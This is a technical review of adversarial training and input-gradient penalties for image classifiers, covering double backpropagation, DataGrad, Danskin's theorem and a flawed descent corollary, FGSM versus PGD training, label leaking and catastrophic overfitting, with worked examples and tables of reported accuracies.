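Lyu and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first general method for penalizing the loss's input gradient in complex models. This is incorrect. More than twenty years earlier, in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), Drucker and Le Cun added a term to the training loss that depended on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. In a 1992 journal paper, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, they explain that small changes to an input should leave the outputs unchanged, and that training can enforce this directly.

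Double backpropagation adds a term to the loss, usually the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the loss's input gradient. To differentiate this term, backpropagation runs twice, first to compute the input gradient and then through all the calculations of the first run to find how each weight affects that gradient. Drucker and Le Cun therefore trained on an exact gradient penalty, while Lyu and colleagues approximated one.

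Lyu and colleagues do not cite this work, but they do mention a 2014 method by Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio, which they criticize for slow training and lower accuracy. That method penalizes each layer's Jacobian separately as an approximation to penalizing the whole network's Jacobian. The 2015 paper's contribution is the derivation, which shows that a worst-case loss leads to a penalty on the gradient's norm rather than its square, that the attacker's norm determines which norm to penalize, and that the coefficient is the attacker's budget.

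### Computing the penalty's derivative

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, returned to the penalty itself. Their method, DataGrad, first posted in January 2016, trains on the ordinary loss plus $\lambda R(g)$, where $R$ can be any differentiable penalty on the input gradient. By the chain rule, the derivative of $R$ with respect to the weights is

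$$\nabla_\theta R = \sum_i v_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{\partial R}{\partial g_i}.$$

For an MNIST network with a million weights, the full matrix of these mixed derivatives has 784 million entries. The formula needs only its product with $v$, which is the rate at which the weight gradient changes as the image moves in the direction $v$. DataGrad estimates this rate by moving the image a small distance $\phi$:

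$$\nabla_\theta R \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\phi v, y) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)}{\phi}.$$

This finite difference approximates the derivative that the formula gives exactly. It takes two forward and two backward passes per update, the same as training on perturbed images.

If $R$ is the $\ell_1$ norm, $v$ is the sign of the gradient and $x + \phi v$ is the FGSM image. Adding the gradient of the ordinary loss gives the total

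$$\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\right)\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\phi v, y).$$

Setting $\lambda = \phi$ cancels the clean term and leaves Nøkland's method. Setting $\lambda = \phi/2$ gives the half-clean loss of Goodfellow and colleagues, which to first order has half the penalty. Setting $\lambda = \phi$ and choosing the $\ell_2$ norm for $R$ gives the training that Lyu and colleagues used.

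Ororbia and colleagues make the same connection but give the wrong setting for it. They say that training only on perturbed images corresponds to removing the ordinary loss from the objective. That would replace the 1 in the formula with 0 and leave the clean gradient with a negative coefficient. Only the penalty would remain, and a network that gave the same answer to every image would minimize it. They also regard the fixed perturbation of Huang and colleagues as a shortcut that drops a non-zero term from the derivative, but that term is zero when the perturbation is the exact maximum.

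They tested three-layer networks of rectified linear units on MNIST, using FGSM against each network's own weights. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, step 0.05 | FGSM, step 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 97.99 | 49.06 | 10.83 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 98.41 | 71.69 | 30.05 |
| DataGrad, $\ell_1$ penalty on the gradient | 98.83 | 94.41 | 83.74 |

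The DataGrad network used $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\phi = 0.1$. If the ordinary loss had a weight of 1, only a tenth of each update came from perturbed images, which makes the improvement more impressive.

The comparison with weight decay is less fair, because a stronger penalty would have narrowed the gap. On images made against the unpenalized network with a step of 0.1, the weight-decay network in the table classified 23.28% correctly. A network with ten times the penalty classified 74.35% correctly, though its accuracy on clean images fell to 97.73%. DataGrad still did better on the adversarial images, with 94.27%. All of these attacks took a single step, so the results don't show how well the networks would have resisted PGD.

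### From MNIST to ImageNet

In 2017 Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez used double backpropagation as a defence against adversarial examples, penalizing the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the input gradient. In 2018 Carl-Johann Simon-Gabriel and colleagues rederived the dual-norm penalty from adversarial training. They also proved that, for many standard architectures before training, the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so larger images should need a stronger penalty.

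Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation too slow for large networks and returned to finite differences in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019). They trained models on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. They described the results as competitive with adversarial training in a fraction of the time.

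Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, judged that no earlier gradient penalty, including that of Lyu and colleagues, had been competitive on ImageNet. They used double backpropagation to train a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, with the $\ell_1$ penalty that Lyu and colleagues had found unnatural, and they used no adversarially perturbed images in training.

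They compared it with the same network trained by a leading adversarial training recipe with three PGD steps. They attacked both with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. Some of these don't use gradients, so gradient masking is less likely to inflate the measured accuracy. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the $\ell_\infty$ budgets assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
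|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| PGD, three steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet, the penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Each batch takes 63% as long, because the penalty needs five passes through the network instead of eight. The two methods are nearly tied at smaller budgets, but that comparison may favor the penalty, since the adversarially trained network was trained only for 4/255. The gap grew at larger budgets but stayed below 10 percentage points under a 100-step PGD attack with budgets up to 32/255.

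The strength of the penalty also suggests that linearization underestimates how much an attack can raise the loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gave the ordinary loss a weight of 0.8 and the penalty, which already included the budget of 4/255, a weight of 1.2. Dividing both weights by 0.8 gives the formula of Lyu and colleagues with a budget of 6/255, which is 1.5 times the test budget. The most robust version from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used weights of 0.6 and 1.4, equivalent to a budget of about 9/255. It reached 52.48% accuracy under AutoAttack but lost about 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

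The method depends heavily on the network's activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, that differed only in this function. One used ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, and another used GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. The table gives accuracies in percent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

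| Training | ReLU: clean | ReLU: AutoAttack | GELU: clean | GELU: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 16.94 | 6.82 | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| PGD, three steps | 59.46 | 31.60 | 59.34 | 32.64 |

With GELU, the penalty comes within three points of adversarial training, but with ReLU it fails completely. Lowering the penalty requires the derivative of a slope, and in a ReLU network the slopes jump wherever a unit switches on or off. The derivative does not account for these jumps, so a weight update that should reduce the penalty may not. Training on perturbed images does not require the derivative of a slope, which is probably why adversarial training worked with the ReLU network. The slopes of maxout units jump in the same way, so the approximation that Lyu and colleagues used may have worked better for their networks than the penalty itself would have.

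Even with smooth units, training collapsed without an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and a low learning rate at the start. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this may be another reason why earlier attempts gave disappointing results. They also report that one-step FGSM training fails without random starting noise, whereas the penalty worked without it. The two methods agree to first order in the budget, but they can behave very differently in training.

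*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses a linear approximation of the network to derive a related penalty that doesn't require computing input gradients. With a fixed penalty strength, robustness improved but test accuracy fell by 1–2%, so the method adjusts the strength at every step to keep the penalty and the ordinary loss at a similar scale.

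## Is it valid to treat the worst-case input as fixed when updating the weights?

The training loops of Huang, Shaham, Lyu and their colleagues hold each perturbation fixed during the weight update, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights.

For one training example, the robust loss is

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Let $\delta^*(\theta)$ be a perturbation that attains this maximum. If it moves smoothly with the weights, the chain rule gives

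$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L + \left(\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta L.$$

Training computes only $\nabla_\theta L$ and drops the term for how the perturbation changes with the weights. This term is zero when the perturbation exactly maximizes the loss. If the maximum is inside the ball, the slope $\nabla_\delta L$ is zero there. If it is on the edge, the loss may still rise in the outward direction, but the perturbation can only move along the edge, and the slope in that direction is zero.

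Suppose the loss is $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, where $\theta$ is the weight, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and both lie between −1 and 1. The worst perturbation is $\delta = \theta$, so it changes as fast as the weight does. The robust loss is therefore $\theta^2/2$, with slope $\theta$. Holding $\delta$ fixed gives a slope of $\delta$, which equals $\theta$ at the worst perturbation. At $\theta = 0.5$ the robust loss is 0.125. A step to $\theta = 0.4$ lowers the loss to 0.075 if $\delta$ remains 0.5, and to 0.08 if $\delta$ is updated to its new worst value of 0.4. Treating the perturbation as fixed thus gives the right slope but a small error in the loss after a finite step.

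### Proposition 3 of Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues prove a version of this result that does not need the perturbation to move smoothly. They assume that the loss is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning except on a set of zero volume. They also assume that the robust loss is Lipschitz continuous, so that moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes it by at most a constant times $d$. Then, for almost all weights,

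$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y),$$

where $\delta^*$ is an exact maximizer for those weights.

The proof starts from Rademacher's theorem that a Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere. It takes weights $\theta_0$ where $\varphi$ has a gradient and fixes the worst perturbation for $\theta_0$. The loss under this fixed perturbation equals $\varphi$ at $\theta_0$ and cannot exceed $\varphi$ anywhere, because $\varphi$ is the maximum over all perturbations. The gap between the two functions is therefore smallest at $\theta_0$. If both have gradients there, the gradient of the gap is zero, so the two gradients are equal.

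This last step requires the frozen loss to have a gradient at $\theta_0$, which the stated assumptions do not guarantee. The inputs where the gradient does not exist have zero volume, but an adversary may choose exactly those inputs. For example, two ReLU units can compute $|x - \theta|$ from a single pixel $x$. If this is the score in a logistic loss, the perturbed loss is $\log(1 + e^{-|x+\delta-\theta|})$. Whenever $\theta$ is within the budget of $x$, the adversary moves the pixel to $\theta$, where the score is zero and the loss is 0.693. The robust loss is constant over these weights, so its slope is zero. The frozen loss has a corner at each such weight, with a slope of ½ on one side and −½ on the other, so it has no gradient there and the formula fails.

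Huang and colleagues say only that differentiability usually holds. Mądry and colleagues later argued similarly that the points where ReLU and max-pooling units are not differentiable can be ignored, because they have measure zero and training will never reach them.

### Danskin's theorem

Mądry and colleagues do not mention Proposition 3 when they compare their work with that of Huang and colleagues. They rely on a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. It requires the set of perturbations to be compact, which a norm ball is, and the weight gradient of the loss to vary continuously with both the weights and the perturbation. The robust loss then has a slope in every direction $h$, at every $\theta$:

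$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta^*(\theta)} \langle h, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \rangle.$$

Here $\Delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of all maximizers, and the slope is the one-sided rate at which $\varphi$ changes as the weights move from $\theta$ in the direction $h$. If there is only one maximizer, $\varphi$ has a gradient, which equals the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at that maximizer.

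Proposition 3 holds for all weights except a set of zero volume. Danskin's theorem also covers weights for which several perturbations tie for the worst, but it requires a smoother loss than a ReLU network has. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the theorem to some losses with corners, but not to those with corners that point upwards, like the one in the example above.

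Ties for the worst perturbation matter even though they occupy zero volume in weight space, because training moves the weights towards them. While one perturbation is strictly the worst, training lowers its loss until another's loss is equally high.

### The false corollary

Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary from Danskin's theorem that covers any maximizer $\bar\delta$, even if it is not unique. Let $h = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\bar\delta, y)$. The corollary states that if $h$ is nonzero, $-h$ is a descent direction, so a small enough step along it lowers the robust loss.

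Their proof computes the slope of the robust loss along the gradient, $+h$. Since $\bar\delta$ is one of the maximizers, the maximum in Danskin's formula is at least $\langle h, h\rangle = \|h\|_2^2 > 0$, so the robust loss rises in that direction. It would also fall along $-h$ if it were differentiable at that point, but at a tie between maximizers it may have a corner, where it can rise in both directions, as $|\theta|$ does at zero.

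The slope that the corollary needs is

$$\varphi'(\theta; -h) = -\min_{\delta \in \Delta^*(\theta)} \langle h, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \rangle.$$

It is negative only if $h$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximizer.

A function of two weights shows how this can fail. Let the loss be $\theta_1 + 2\delta\theta_2$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so that the robust loss is $\theta_1 + 2|\theta_2|$. At $(0, 0)$ every $\delta$ gives a loss of zero, so all of them are maximizers. An attack that returns $\delta = 1$ gives the gradient $(1, 2)$. A step of −0.1 times this gradient leads to $(-0.1, -0.2)$, where the robust loss is $-0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3$. A shorter step doesn't help, because the robust loss always rises by three times the step size. A descent direction does exist, since a step of −0.1 times $(1, 0)$ lowers the robust loss to −0.1.

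Near a tie, the gradient is correct, but following it lowers the robust loss only if the step is very short. At $(0, 0.01)$, the only maximizer is $\delta = 1$ and the robust loss is 0.02. A step size of 0.1 raises the loss to 0.28, and only step sizes below about 0.013 lower it.

### How much the error matters in training

The same problem can arise in ordinary logistic regression. Suppose an input has 784 coordinates, one equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, with the label +1 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. If the weight on the non-zero coordinate is 1 and all the other weights are 0, the worst-case margin is 0.9. The other 783 coordinates have no effect on the loss, so once the non-zero coordinate is lowered to 0.9, any change to the others within the budget gives a worst-case input.

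PGD from a random start leaves the 783 coordinates with zero weight at their random starting values. A gradient step for logistic regression adds a multiple of the perturbed input to the weights, so it gives each of these zero weights a small random value. The adversary can exploit all of them at once. If the multiple is 0.01, the worst-case margin falls from 0.9 to about 0.87, and the robust loss rises. FGSM instead leaves these coordinates unchanged because their slope is zero, so the step changes only the useful weight and the worst-case margin rises to 0.908.

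Large batches also help. With 100 copies of this input, each with an independent random start, the random values mostly cancel when averaged, and the worst-case margin rises to about 0.905.

A step that raises the robust loss can still be part of a successful run. In the two-weight example, the first step moved the weights to $(-0.1, -0.2)$ and raised the loss to 0.3. The worst perturbation there is $\delta = -1$, with gradient $(1, -2)$, so another step of the same size moves the weights to $(-0.2, 0)$ and lowers the loss to −0.2. Two steps along the better direction $(1, 0)$ would have reached the same point.

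This zigzag is typical of functions that are convex in the weights. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states Danskin's theorem for that case, where the gradient at any maximizer is a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the graph from below. A short enough step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to the minimum, even if it raises the loss. The false corollary therefore does little harm in adversarial training of logistic regression, which is convex. Deep networks are not convex in their weights, so this guarantee does not extend to them.

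Ties, or at least near-ties, seem common in deep networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times on the same images and found maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. Cevher shows the same pattern in the seminar slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* and concludes that the worst perturbation is typically not unique. Even if the losses are not exactly tied, a weight update of ordinary size may make a different perturbation the worst.

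### Combining several worst cases

The error remained in the literature for about six years. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example raises the robust loss at any learning rate. The paper also proposed a replacement, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi).

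DDi runs PGD from several starting points and computes the weight gradient $g_m$ at each of the $M$ resulting perturbations. It then finds the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length,

$$\min_{\alpha} \Big\| \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m g_m \Big\|_2, \qquad \alpha_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m \alpha_m = 1,$$

and steps in the opposite direction. If this average is not zero, it has a positive inner product with every $g_m$, so a small step lowers the loss at all $M$ perturbations.

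In the two-weight example, attacks that return $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$ give the gradients $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, whose shortest weighted average is $(1, 0)$. The method depends on the attacks finding sufficiently different maximizers. If they return $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the gradients are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the shortest weighted average is $(1, 1)$. Adding −0.1 times this vector to the weights raises the robust loss to 0.1. Each update also needs $M$ attacks and $M$ weight gradients instead of one of each.

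Latorre and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, using networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization, DDi was more stable than PGD training and improved robustness faster early on. PGD training still did better with ReLU and batch normalization, the setup people most often use, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

Raina, Tan, Cevher and colleagues (2024) applied DDi to text in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews and attacked it with TextFooler, which replaces words. They then repeated the attack after calibration, which rescales the model's scores so that its confidence matches its accuracy. The attacker uses the rescaled model only to find adversarial examples, then tries them on the original model. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent.

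| Training | Direct attack | Attack after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82 | – |
| Ordinary, normalized gradients | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| PGD | 19.92 | – |
| PGD, normalized gradients | 58.02 | 17.73 |
| DDi | 56.54 | 18.36 |

DDi appeared to triple the accuracy under attack, but calibration removed nearly all of the gain. Raina and colleagues traced the effect to DDi's normalization, which divides the combined gradient by its length so that every step is equally long. Networks trained this way had an average confidence of 99.97% on clean reviews, which left almost no change in confidence to guide the attack. Without the division, average confidence was 96.98%, close to that of ordinary training. This gradient masking doesn't contradict the argument about descent directions, but it means that robustness gains from DDi need to be tested with calibrated scores or without normalization.

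Two of DDi's inventors then changed the objective in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023). The adversary maximizes the amount by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's, while the network still minimizes cross-entropy. With more than two classes, the adversary's perturbation need not maximize the cross-entropy, so the argument for treating the perturbation as fixed no longer holds in general.

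### When the maximizer is only approximate

All of these results assume an exact maximizer, but the 2015 methods take one step based on a linear approximation. Huang and colleagues prove Proposition 3 for the exact worst case, then use an approximate one in their algorithm and give no result for the approximate case.

An inexact maximizer can stop training. In an example from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, the loss is $\max(\theta x', 0)^2$, where $\theta$ is the weight, and the adversary may change the original input, 0, to any $x'$ between −1 and 1. At $\theta = 1$, the worst input is $x' = 1$, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to the weight is 2. But a gradient attack that starts at the original input does not move, because the loss is flat there. The weight gradient at that point is also zero, so the weight never changes.

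Updating the weights at a local maximum can send training in the wrong direction. Suppose the loss has two peaks, with heights $1 + \theta$ and $2 - \theta$. At $\theta = 0$ the robust loss is 2, but an attack that finds only the lower peak returns a slope of +1. A step to $\theta = -0.1$ lowers that peak to 0.9 and raises the robust loss to 2.1. Mądry and colleagues defend the use of local maxima by applying Danskin's theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. Their argument covers only the loss in that region, and the loss may rise elsewhere in the ball.

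With the one-step method FGSM, the update at least lowers the loss at the perturbation that the attack would find almost everywhere, because a small enough change in the weights leaves the signs of the loss gradient with respect to the input unchanged. When a sign does flip, the perturbation jumps, and the gradient used for the update does not account for the jump. With an $\ell_2$ step, the perturbation changes direction as the weights change, and the update leaves this out. The resulting error in the gradient is of order $\varepsilon^2$, so it is small if $\varepsilon$ is small and the loss is not too curved.

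*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is solved inexactly, and justifies adversarial training by its results in practice. Mądry and colleagues also appeal to experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. But they measured that loss with PGD, so the decrease shows progress only against perturbations that PGD can find.

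## How close does one gradient step come to the worst case?

The single step of the 2015 methods finds the worst case only if the slope of the loss at the original input predicts well how the loss changes throughout the uncertainty set.

### When one slope is enough

Suppose that changing a one-pixel image by $\delta$ changes its loss by $2\delta - 10\delta^2$, and the budget is 0.3. The slope at the original image is 2, so linearization predicts that a full step to $\delta = 0.3$ will raise the loss by 0.6. The loss actually changes by $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$, so the perturbed image is easier to classify than the original. PGD with steps of 0.02 reaches $\delta = 0.1$ after five steps. The slope there is zero and the loss has risen by 0.1, the largest increase possible within the budget.

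For any budget up to 0.1, the full single step reaches the exact worst case, although linearization still overstates the increase in loss. At a budget of 0.05, for example, the predicted increase is 0.1 and the actual increase is 0.075. Between 0.1 and 0.2, the full step raises the loss by less than the maximum, and beyond 0.2 it lowers the loss.

For a general loss, the error of the linear approximation is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, the curvature term in the expansion by Lyu and colleagues. This error grows with the square of the perturbation's size, while the predicted gain grows linearly, so halving the budget halves the error relative to the gain.

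Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that FGSM finds the exact worst case if the input gradient is constant inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. A weaker condition is enough: the loss's slope with respect to each pixel never changes sign in the ball. Moving each pixel by the full budget in its loss-raising direction then raises the loss, whatever the values of the other pixels.

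Whether a deep network meets either condition depends on its weights, which change during training. The loss on images perturbed by one gradient step can fall because the network becomes robust, or because its loss surface becomes curved in a way that makes the step miss the worst-case perturbation.

### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (November 2016). Earlier work had mostly used small data sets. They trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on 50 machines. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and gave these a weight of 0.3, so perturbed images made up about 23% of the loss. Huang and colleagues had instead perturbed the whole batch.

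Networks trained with one fixed perturbation size became robust only to that size, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a random size for each image, up to 16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Their attack took one signed step, as FGSM does, but towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability instead of away from the true label.

The table gives their accuracies in percent at a budget of 8. The iterative attacks took ten steps of size 1.

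| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2 | 74.5 |
| Ten steps towards the least likely class | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Ten steps away from the true label | 26.4 | 23.5 |

One-step adversarial training nearly closed the gap in accuracy between clean and one-step adversarial images. It improved accuracy by about one percentage point against attacks that took ten steps towards the least likely class. The network did slightly worse than an ordinarily trained one against attacks that took ten steps away from the true label.

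Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples and reported no benefit. It required a lot of computation, did not make the networks robust, and significantly reduced clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

Mądry and colleagues reported the opposite seven months later on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They too found that network size matters, because their smallest networks predicted the same class for every image when trained on PGD examples. The two papers used different data, networks and mixtures of clean and perturbed images, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results. The three-step PGD recipe that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used as a baseline in 2024 worked on ImageNet, so the dataset itself was not the obstacle.

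### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images with a perturbation limit of 8. Accuracy under a true worst-case attack can't exceed clean accuracy, because the adversary can always choose a perturbation of zero. FGSM therefore fell short of the worst case here, since it raised the network's accuracy.

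They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the step is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognize it and read the label from it.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, FGSM adds $-\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$ to every image labeled +1 and $+\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$ to every image labeled −1, so the perturbation is a faint pattern that reveals the class. The linear classifier can't use this pattern, since reversing its weights would reverse the perturbation too. A deep network can use it, because the network can have one slope at the original image, where FGSM computes the gradient, and respond quite differently at a distance of $\varepsilon$.

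Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared if the attack was iterative or did not use the true label. They recommended using the network's own prediction instead of the true label. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack does not receive true labels, and argues that it can happen in any network trained on one-step examples. One possible reason is that the predicted label is usually the true one, so an attack based on it reveals nearly as much about the true label.

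Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues. With a maximum perturbation of 0.3, it leaked labels on at most 79 of 10,000 test images. The effect was small compared with the errors from FGSM, so nobody had noticed it in 2014.

### FGSM against PGD in 2017

Mądry and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The table shows percent accuracies for their wide network, a ResNet with ten times the usual number of filters.

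| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The FGSM-trained network is almost perfect against FGSM but has no robustness against PGD. Its accuracy is higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, which again indicates label leaking. Adding a small random move before the FGSM step hardly lowers its accuracy, which is still 95.0%. For the PGD-trained network, FGSM and PGD give much more similar results, so one step comes far closer to the worst case.

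Further evidence is that FGSM images computed on another network, an ordinary wide one, reduced the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 53.7%. A one-step attacker who knew nothing about the target's weights therefore did far more damage than one who had its exact gradients. This is a sign of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the network's gradients don't lead attacks to them. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also cites a finding that the robustness gained from one-step training came mainly from gradient masking.

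Mądry and colleagues limit their conclusion to large budgets. In the first version of their paper, they say that with a smaller budget, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those PGD finds, which makes FGSM a reasonable adversary to train against.

This table does not include the 2015 networks, so the 0.0% does not apply to them. Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 0.5. A sign perturbation of 8/255 on a colour image with 3,072 coordinates has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7, which is about 3.5 times the length they used if their pixels also ranged from 0 to 1. Linearization should have been more accurate at the shorter length. Shaham and colleagues did not state their radius, so their networks cannot be compared in this way.

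### 100,000 restarts

If one step can miss the worst case so badly, PGD might miss it too. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses clustered closely, without outliers, on both ordinary and PGD-trained networks. They were much lower on the PGD-trained ones.

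These peaks, with nearly equal loss, lay about as far apart as random points in the ball. Halfway between two of them, the loss was lower but still well above the loss at a random point. Some of the adversarial perturbations even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. Linearization predicts that such perturbations lower the loss, so no single step based on that gradient could have found them.

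The clustering shows that the starting point has little effect on PGD's result for these images, but not that PGD finds the maximum, since every run could miss the same narrow peak. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find much better maxima. Over a whole test set, more runs and steps still lowered their MNIST network's accuracy, from 93.2% under one run of 40 steps to 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps.

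### A random start

After 2017 many researchers regarded FGSM training as useless. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it by changing where the step begins:

$$\delta = \Pi\big(\eta + \alpha\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is a random point in the $\ell_\infty$ ball, and $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ are the step size and projection, as in PGD. The attack still needs only one input gradient.

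The table gives accuracies, in percent, for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.37 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.33 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.17 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.06 |
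| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

In 2017, Florian Tramèr and colleagues had proposed a random start that moved each pixel up or down by $\varepsilon/2$ before a gradient step of the same size. Each pixel therefore changed by either 0 or $\varepsilon$ in total. When Wong and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks this way, accuracy under PGD averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Their own version averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

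They also checked small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which proves for each image whether any allowed perturbation changes the label, so gradient masking can't affect the result. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the solver verified 96.8% of images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

Wong and colleagues describe their one-step method as equally effective as PGD training. Its 46.06% matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but PGD training in Wong and colleagues' own setup reached 50.69%, more than four points higher than the one-step method.

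Most of the time they saved came from changes that also speed up PGD training. On their hardware, the original PGD training took 4,966 minutes. With a learning rate that rises and then falls, lower-precision arithmetic and a different network, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes. Replacing PGD with FGSM reduced this to 6.3 minutes.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from a sudden collapse during training, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A reasonably robust network loses all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs, while its accuracy against FGSM stays high or rises. Unlike ordinary overfitting, the collapse also affects the training images, so a quick PGD test on one training batch can detect it. Stopping training at that point gave a network with 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

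Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step reached nearly as high a loss as PGD did. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

They tracked how much the slope varied using gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a random point in its ball. It equals 1 if the two gradients always point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the original image was no longer useful for predicting the gradient elsewhere in the ball.

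The same collapse occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small pixel noise, which switched ReLU units on and off and changed the slopes. Setting this filter to zero restored the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to individual filters.

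### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by exactly $\varepsilon$, so the network trains only on corners of the ball and may become robust only there. A step of $2\varepsilon$ also ends at a corner from any starting point, which fits the failure at 16/255.

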